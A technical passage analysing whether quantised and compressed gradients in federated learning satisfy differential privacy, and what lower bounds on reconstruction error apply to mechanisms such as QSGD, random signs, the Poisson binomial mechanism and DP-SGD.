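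The condition holds only if neighbouring datasets always produce the same message. Changing one person's data at a time can turn any dataset into any other, so all datasets would have to produce the same message.

QSGD rounds at random but still fails to guarantee differential privacy, because it always sends zero for an entry that is exactly zero. Suppose an entry is zero for one dataset and 0.01 for a neighbouring dataset, in a gradient of length 1. With two levels above zero, QSGD sends a nonzero value for the second dataset with probability 0.02. That value rules out the first dataset, so no finite $\varepsilon$ works unless $\delta$ is at least 0.02. A whole row of the gradient can change in this way when a ReLU neuron is inactive for one dataset and active for the other. With hundreds of such entries, QSGD will almost certainly send at least one nonzero value.

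Random rounding has the same problem away from zero. An entry can only go to one of the two nearest levels. Youn, Hu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Randomized Quantization is All You Need for Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* that this immediately breaks differential privacy.

*Breaking the Communication-Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoff with f-Differential Privacy* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2023) analyses a ternary rule of the same form as TernGrad's. With a fixed scale $B$ and entries no larger than $c$, the rule satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = c/B$. The guarantee no longer holds if clients also send a scale that depends on their data, because the scale itself leaks information. Even with a fixed scale, the guarantee is weak, because $B = 100c$ gives a $\delta$ of 0.01 for each entry.

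A gradient can fail this test even when an attacker cannot rebuild the data. *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* gives the example of a linear model whose gradient reveals only the sum of the inputs in a batch. That gradient is not differentially private, but nobody can separate the inputs without prior knowledge.

### Quantisers with a guarantee

Quantisers with a guarantee clip each entry to a range from $-c$ to $c$ that does not depend on the data, and they give every possible message a positive probability. The simplest is the random sign that Jin and colleagues analyse. For an entry $x$ and a constant $A > c$, the client sends

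$$+1 \text{ with probability } \frac{A+x}{2A}, \qquad -1 \text{ otherwise}.$$

Multiplying the result by $A$ gives the right value on average. Jin and colleagues prove that one entry has

$$\varepsilon = \ln\frac{A+c}{A-c}, \qquad \delta = 0.$$

With $c = 0.5$ and $A = 1.25$, the client sends a minus with probability 0.68 for neuron 1's entry of −0.45 in the four-pixel example, and with probability 0.52 for the entry −0.05. The guarantee is $\varepsilon = \ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$. If $A$ equalled $c$, an entry of 0.5 would always produce a plus and $\varepsilon$ would be infinite, even though the client would still send only one bit.

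Using a single bit loses little accuracy. *Privacy-Preserving Quantized Federated Learning with Diverse Precision* describes the standard alternative, adding Laplace noise of variance $2\rho^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $\rho$ is the largest possible change in the entry. Here $\rho = 1, so the variance would be 2.8, while the random sign has a variance of at most 1.6. Laplace noise is more accurate for small entries only when $\varepsilon$ is above about 2.3.

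Other quantisers use more levels. In the Poisson binomial mechanism of Chen, Özgür and Kairouz (2022), in *The Poisson binomial mechanism for secure and private federated learning*, the client tosses a biased coin $m$ times and sends the number of heads, $Z$. The entry sets the bias:

$$p = \frac12 + \frac{\theta x}{c}, \qquad 0 \le \theta \le \frac14.$$

The server decodes the count as $\frac{c}{m\theta}\left(Z - \frac m2\right)$. With $c = 0.5$, $\theta = 1/4$ and $m = 4$, the possible values are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

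The randomised quantisation mechanism of Youn and colleagues can use the same five values. For an entry of 0.5, it works as follows:

1. The client widens the range from ±0.5 to ±1 and places the five levels evenly across it.
2. It keeps the two outer levels and keeps each of the three inner ones with probability $q$, here 1/2.
3. It rounds the entry at random to one of the two nearest surviving levels, with probabilities that make the result correct on average.

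If the level 0.5 survives, the client sends 0.5. If it does not survive but 0 does, the entry lies halfway between 0 and 1, and the client sends each with probability 1/2. Working through all the cases gives the last row of this table, which shows how likely each value is for an entry of 0.5:

| Quantiser | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | ε for one entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random rounding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |
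| Poisson binomial | 0.004 | 0.047 | 0.211 | 0.422 | 0.316 | 4.4 |
| Randomised quantisation | 0.031 | 0.042 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.302 | 2.5 |

An entry of −0.5 has the same probabilities in reverse order. Randomised quantisation is 12 times as likely to produce the value 0.5 from an entry of 0.5 as from one of −0.5, and $\ln 12$ is about 2.5.

All three quantisers round to the same levels and need the same 2.3 bits, so the differences in $\varepsilon$ come entirely from the randomness. The randomness that lowers $\varepsilon$ also adds noise. For an entry of zero, the error has a variance of 0 under ordinary rounding, 0.25 under the Poisson binomial mechanism and 0.28 under randomised quantisation. Reducing the number of levels to two adds a little more noise, with a random sign at $\varepsilon = \ln 12$ having a variance of 0.35 at zero.

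Youn and colleagues prove a general bound for one entry, where $m$ is now the number of levels and $\Delta$ is the amount added at each end of the range:

$$\varepsilon \le \ln\left(2(1-q)^2\left(1 + \frac{c}{\Delta}\right)\right) + m\ln\frac{1}{1-q}.$$

The bound is infinite if either random step is removed. With $\Delta = 0$, an entry of $c$ always produces the top level, and with $q = 1$, every level survives. The bound is also loose: for the paper's main setting of 16 levels, $q = 0.42$ and $\Delta = c$, it gives 9.0, while the exact probabilities give about 5.5.

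In Youn and colleagues' experiments on handwritten characters, the randomised mechanism trained a more accurate model than the Poisson binomial one and had a better privacy score. But the privacy scores cover only a single gradient entry, whereas accuracy was measured for the whole model. Youn and colleagues leave the theory for whole gradients to future work.

**Dropping entries at random.** Jin and colleagues also propose a ternary compressor, which sends an entry $x$ as $+1$ with probability $(A+x)/(2B)$, as $-1$ with probability $(A-x)/(2B)$, and as zero otherwise. The probability of a zero is $1 - A/B$ for every entry, so an observer who sees a zero learns nothing about the entry's value.

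To measure the benefit, they use f-differential privacy, which describes how well an attacker can tell two neighbouring datasets apart. If the attacker accepts a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, then $f(\alpha)$ is the lowest possible rate of misses. Pure guessing gives $1 - \alpha$. *TernaryVote* (2024), which uses the same compressor for distributed training, states the formula as

$$f(\alpha) = \begin{cases} 1 - \frac{A+c}{A-c}\,\alpha & \text{for } 0 \le \alpha \le \frac{A-c}{2B}, \\ 1 - \frac cB - \alpha & \text{for } \frac{A-c}{2B} \le \alpha \le 1 - \frac{A+c}{2B}, \\ \frac{A-c}{A+c}(1-\alpha) & \text{for larger } \alpha. \end{cases}$$

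With $c = 0.5$, $A = 1.25$ and $B = 2.5$, the client drops half of the entries. An attacker with a false-alarm rate of 30% then misses at least 50% of the time, compared with 30% for the random sign and 70% for guessing. The worst-case $\varepsilon$ is still $\ln(7/3)$, because a nonzero message reveals as much as before. Dropping half also doubles the error variance for entries near zero.

### Protecting a whole gradient

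A guarantee for one entry implies little about a gradient with millions of entries. If each of the 11.7 million entries in a ResNet-18 gradient has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.85, the values add up to almost 10 million.

Jin and colleagues prove a much tighter result for large gradients. Applying the ternary compressor to $d$ entries is about as private as asking the attacker to distinguish two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose centres are $\mu$ apart, where

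$$\mu = \frac{2\sqrt d\,c}{\sqrt{AB - c^2}}.$$

The error variance of each entry is $AB - x^2$. Both formulas depend on $A$ and $B$ only through their product, so a client can lower $A$ and raise $B$ by the same factor, and so send fewer nonzero entries, without losing privacy or accuracy, as long as $A$ stays above $c$. However, this does not reduce the noise, which is large. For ResNet-18 and $\mu = 1$, a random sign needs $A \approx 6{,}800c$, so an entry at the top of its range produces a plus only 50.007% of the time. If clients clip their gradients to length $C$, about 47 million of them would have to take part to reduce the noise in their average to $C$. Gaussian noise with the same guarantee is no smaller.

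Secure aggregation lowers this number to about 6,800 clients, because the server sees only the sum and each client needs to add only a share of the noise. That is the setting of Agarwal, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *cpSGD*. Their clients round each entry at random and then add binomial noise, which is the number of heads in a series of coin tosses minus its average. The sum of such noise over all clients is again binomial. If the client scales the noise by $s$, the main part of the guarantee is

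$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{\Delta_2\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{s\sqrt{Np(1-p)}},$$

where $N$ is the total number of tosses per entry, $p$ the chance of heads and $\Delta_2$ the largest distance between the gradients of neighbours. It matches the formula for Gaussian noise.

The theorem also requires $Np(1-p)$ to be at least $23\ln(10d/\delta)$. For ResNet-18, fair coins and $\delta = 10^{-9}$, this means at least 3,600 tosses per entry. Rounding makes the numbers whole, which secure aggregation requires, but it contributes nothing to the guarantee and adds terms to the full formula that make $\varepsilon$ slightly worse. Agarwal and colleagues say it is unclear what privacy, if any, earlier compression schemes offer. Their own bounds are loose. In one case with 500 tosses, they gave $\varepsilon = 3.18$ and $\delta = 0.044$, while the exact analysis by Jin and colleagues gives 1.67 and 0.039.

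In the Poisson binomial mechanism, stronger privacy takes fewer bits instead of more. Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee for the sum over $n$ clients using Rényi differential privacy, a variant that makes losses easy to add up over rounds. At order $\alpha$, the loss grows in proportion to

$$\frac{d\,m\,\theta^2\,\alpha}{n}.$$

The squared error is inversely proportional to $nm\theta^2$. One toss with $\theta = 1/4$ therefore gives about the same privacy and accuracy as four tosses with $\theta = 1/8$, so a client gains nothing from the extra levels. But the privacy guarantee depends on the other clients. If the server saw one client's count directly, $\varepsilon$ would be $m\ln 3$ per entry at $\theta = 1/4$.

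The guarantee should still hold if the server alters the model to remove the other clients' gradients from the sum. Clients with zero gradients still toss fair coins, so their noise still masks the target's gradient. Fake clients that add no noise would remove this protection.

*PBM-VFL* (2025) extends the Poisson binomial mechanism to the setting where the parties hold different features of the same people. *Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Adaptable Mechanism* (2026) is one of several papers that use dithering, in which the client adds a random offset before rounding and the server subtracts it afterwards. This makes the rounding error independent of the entry. Drawing the step size at random as well can make the error Gaussian, so the client does not need to add noise separately. However, the quantiser is deterministic to a server that knows the offset and the step size, so the privacy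 guarantee can cover only parties that see nothing but the decoded update, such as other clients.

Block averaging can reduce the total noise needed for a given privacy guarantee. Even after the client multiplies each block mean by $\sqrt k$, two gradients are no further apart than they were before averaging. The client can therefore add the same noise per entry to $d/k$ numbers instead of $d$, which cuts the total noise variance by a factor of $k$. In the language models that Wen, Luo and colleagues measured, averaging in blocks of four kept about half of the gradient's squared length, so the signal-to-noise ratio would roughly double, though the bias from a fixed partition would remain.

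### Lower bounds on reconstruction error

Differential privacy hides whether a record was used, which is often more protection than a client needs. An alternative is to prove a lower bound on reconstruction error, which no attack can beat on average.

Four recent works prove such bounds. *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* covers two-layer networks. *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks* uses the Cramér–Rao inequality from statistics. Tan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, use mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, use rate-distortion theory, which relates the accuracy of a description to its length in bits. None of them works out a bound for plain rounding or block means, but their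 theorems differ in how far they reach:

| Bound | Main assumptions | Block means without noise | Rounded gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* | Two layers, random Gaussian weights, Gaussian noise on the gradient | Not covered | Not covered |
| *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks* | Message probabilities change smoothly with the image | Not covered | Some random quantisers |
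| Tan and colleagues | The data has a probability density | Covered, but the bound is zero | Covered |
| Bourne and Allison | Independent records of finite precision, and a limit on the information leaked | Covered if such a limit exists | Covered if such a limit exists |

**Two images with one message.** Deterministic coarsening allows a simpler argument. If two images produce the same message, an attack returns the same answer for both, so its error on at least one of them must be at least half the distance between the two images.

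In the four-pixel example with averaged weight gradients, the images $(0.85, 0, 0.5, 0.65)$ and $(1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5)$ produce the same message as the true image. They are a Euclidean distance of 0.47 apart, so every attack has a mean squared error of at least 0.014 on at least one of them, equivalent to a PSNR of at most 18.5 dB. This bound holds whatever the attacker's computing power, but an attack may reconstruct the other image more accurately. With fine rounding, images that share a message are nearly identical, so the lower bound on the error is close to zero.

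An average-case bound needs a prior over images. Take a classifier with one layer, ten classes and all weights at zero, so that the bias gradients reveal only the label. Suppose the 784 pixels are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If the gradients are averaged in aligned blocks of four, the attacker's average squared error per pixel is at least 0.0625. That error corresponds to a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 12.0 dB, compared with 10.8 dB for guessing grey everywhere. Real images are much smoother, so their averages reveal more.

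### Bounds that depend on noise

*Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* proves that, for a two-layer network with $m$ hidden neurons, inputs with $n$ values and Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on the gradient, the worst-case error is at least of the order of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac nm}.$$

The bound omits constants and logarithmic factors, so it can't give a figure in decibels. It is also zero when $\sigma$ is zero. The analysis covers clipping, dropout, pruning and several local steps, but only with noise added to the gradient. Pruning replaces $m$ with $(1-\hat p)m$, where $\hat p$ is the share of the gradient's squared sensitivity to the image that lies in the pruned entries. To double the bound, pruning would have to remove three quarters of that sensitivity.

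*Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks* gives a bound with explicit constants:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat x - x\rVert^2 \ge \frac{n^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}(J_F) + n\,\lambda_1(J_P)}.$$

Here $J_F$ is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the message probabilities respond to small changes in the image. $J_P$ describes the prior in the same way, and $\lambda_1$ is its largest eigenvalue. Including the prior matters because some earlier bounds apply only to attacks that are correct on average for every image, which excludes attacks that use a prior. Bourne and Allison point out that an error of 1 per pixel counted as perfect privacy under one such bound, although guessing the middle of the range never gives an error above 0.25.

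The theorem assumes that probabilities change smoothly, and its results are meaningless when they don't. Under deterministic rounding, small changes to the image almost never alter the message, so the formula would give a Fisher information of zero and imply that even 16-bit rounding hides everything. Block means without noise have the opposite problem, because an exact number has infinite Fisher information. In QSGD, an entry a fraction $t$ of the way between two levels $\Delta$ apart has Fisher information $1/(\Delta^2 t(1-t))$, and the average over all positions is also infinite.

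The random sign meets the assumptions if $A$ is greater than $c$ and the gradient changes smoothly without clipping. The sign of an entry $g$ then carries information $1/(A^2 - g^2)$ about $g$. In the zero-weight classifier, the entries for pixel $x_j$ are $-0.9x_j$ for the true class and $0.1x_j$ for each of the other nine. With $c = 0.9$ and $A = 2.25$, which again gives $\varepsilon \approx 0.85$ per entry, the ten signs together carry information of at most 0.21 about $x_j$.

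Now let each pixel independently have the bell-shaped density $30x^2(1-x)^2$, for which the prior term is 40. The average squared error per pixel is then at least

$$\frac{1}{40 + 0.21} = 0.0249,$$

which corresponds to 16.0 dB. Guessing 0.5 for every pixel gives 14.5 dB, so the signs cannot help much. The gap of 1.5 dB comes almost entirely from the looseness of the bound, which would also be 16.0 dB with no message at all. Information adds up over messages, however, and after about 200 messages about the same image at the same weights, it would match the prior term. Plain signs would reveal even less in this layer, but no guarantee would carry over to other layers or data.

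The bound also covers block means with Gaussian noise. If the client multiplies each mean by $\sqrt k$ before adding the noise, aligned blocks along one neuron reduce the Fisher information in the first layer by a factor of $k$, but blocks across neurons with equal sensitivities $\delta_i$ don't reduce it.

### Why the number of bits sent is a weak limit

Tan and colleagues prove a bound that applies to any message $W$:

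$$\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat x - x\rVert^2 \ge \frac{e^{2h(x)/n}}{2\pi e}\,e^{-2I(x;W)/n}.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the differential entropy of the data, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and $I(x;W)$ is the mutual information between the data and the message. $I(x;W)$ is infinite when the message is exact and has no noise, so the bound is zero for block means, even for the aligned blocks of four above, which provably hide part of the image.

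A rounded gradient has a finite length, and a message of $b$ bits cannot carry more than $b$ bits of information. For independent, uniform pixels, no attack can therefore exceed

$$12.3 + 6.02\,\frac bn\ \text{dB},$$

where the PSNR comes from the average squared error. Each extra bit per pixel raises this ceiling by 6 dB, and gradients have far more entries than images have pixels. The signs of a ResNet-18 gradient amount to about 3,800 bits per value of a CIFAR image, for a ceiling of about 23,000 dB. To bring the ceiling down to 20 dB, the client could send only about 3,900 bits, or one bit for every 3,000 entries.

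The limit becomes useful when messages are very short. QSGD with one level above zero and a single scale sends about 86,000 bits for ResNet-18, or 0.57 bits per value of an ImageNet photograph. The ceiling is then 15.8 dB if the pixels are independent and uniform. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs resemble each other, which lowers the entropy. The ceiling rises by 6 dB for each bit per value of this reduction, so a reduction of three bits per value would raise it to 34 dB, which rules out very little.

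The bit count is so weak because it treats every bit as new information about the image. In the earlier example of a ten-neuron layer, the client sends ten signs per pixel, which gives a ceiling of 73 dB. If the image has no black pixels, however, those signs can carry at most ten bits of information about it in total, and the same theorem then gives a ceiling of 12.4 dB.

Randomising the signs lowers the information in a message without shortening it. A random sign with $A = 2.5c$ carries at most 0.12 bits per entry instead of 1. Keeping the total for ResNet-18 below 3,900 bits takes $A \approx 46c$, compared with $6{,}800c$ for differential privacy with $\mu = 1$. Hiding the content of a CIFAR image to this degree would therefore need about 1/20,000 of the noise variance that differential privacy required, at least for one message and the idealised pixels assumed here.

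Tan and colleagues recommend limiting the leaked information directly. Their clients add noise to the training data so that each round reveals at most $\kappa$ nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). On CIFAR-10 with LeNet, the squared error of a gradient inversion attack rose from 0.14 without a defence to 0.33 at $\kappa = 300$ and 0.72 at $\kappa = 50$. These results are for one attack, and the theorem guarantees nothing at $\kappa = 300$ over their 10,000 rounds, because the limit then allows up to 3 million nats, or nearly 1,000 for each value of an image.

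They also analyse compression, but only in combination with Gaussian noise. Removing a direction from the gradient removes its share of the information, and removing the directions in which gradients vary most gives the most protection. The analysis applies to block averaging with noise, which protects well only if the differences within blocks vary a lot from image to image.

### The rate-distortion bound

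Bourne and Allison published their bound in October 2026. It assumes a very strong attacker, who knows every other training record, the distribution that the records come from and all the model updates. Let $\gamma$ be the number of bits that training then reveals about the remaining record. For any reconstruction $\hat z$ of a chosen description $z$ of the record with $m$ values,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z - \hat z\rVert^2 \ge \frac{m}{2\pi e}\,2^{2(h(\tilde z) - \gamma)/m} - ms^2.$$

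Here $\tilde z$ is $z$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$. The noise is used only in the proof, to give finite-precision data a usable entropy. The description can be the pixels or the features used by LPIPS, so the theorem can bound perceptual similarity as well as pixel error. To tighten the result for large images, Bourne and Allison split the description into small blocks and estimate the entropy of each from sample data.

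They compute $\gamma$ only for DP-SGD, a training method that clips the gradient of each example and adds Gaussian noise. On photographs of faces with $\varepsilon = 16$, which is usually considered weak privacy, no attack could reduce the typical pixel error below 51% of the error of the best guess made without access to training. The classifier's accuracy was 96.1%, one percentage point lower than without privacy. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the lower limit on the error was 68–75% on four datasets. These limits apply to the average error over the population, so an attack may still rebuild some individual images more accurately.

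The theorem depends on the mechanism only through $\gamma$, so it would also cover a quantiser if its $\gamma$ were worked out. The easiest case is a client that adds DP-SGD noise before averaging or rounding the gradient. Neither step can add information about the record, so the bound for the noisy gradient still holds.

This case also shows that an update can leak far fewer bits than are sent. If every example takes part in a single update and the noise on each entry has a standard deviation equal to the clipping length, $\gamma$ is at most 0.72 bits, whatever the number of parameters. For ResNet-18, sending only the sign of each entry in that update would take 11.7 million bits.

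Bourne and Allison found that some leaked bits are more useful to an attacker than others. They compared DP-SGD with a code designed to describe the image as well as possible in the same number of bits, and each bit of the code helped reconstruction much more. The bound must hold even if every leaked bit is as useful as possible, so it probably understates the protection that a noisy, coarsened gradient provides.
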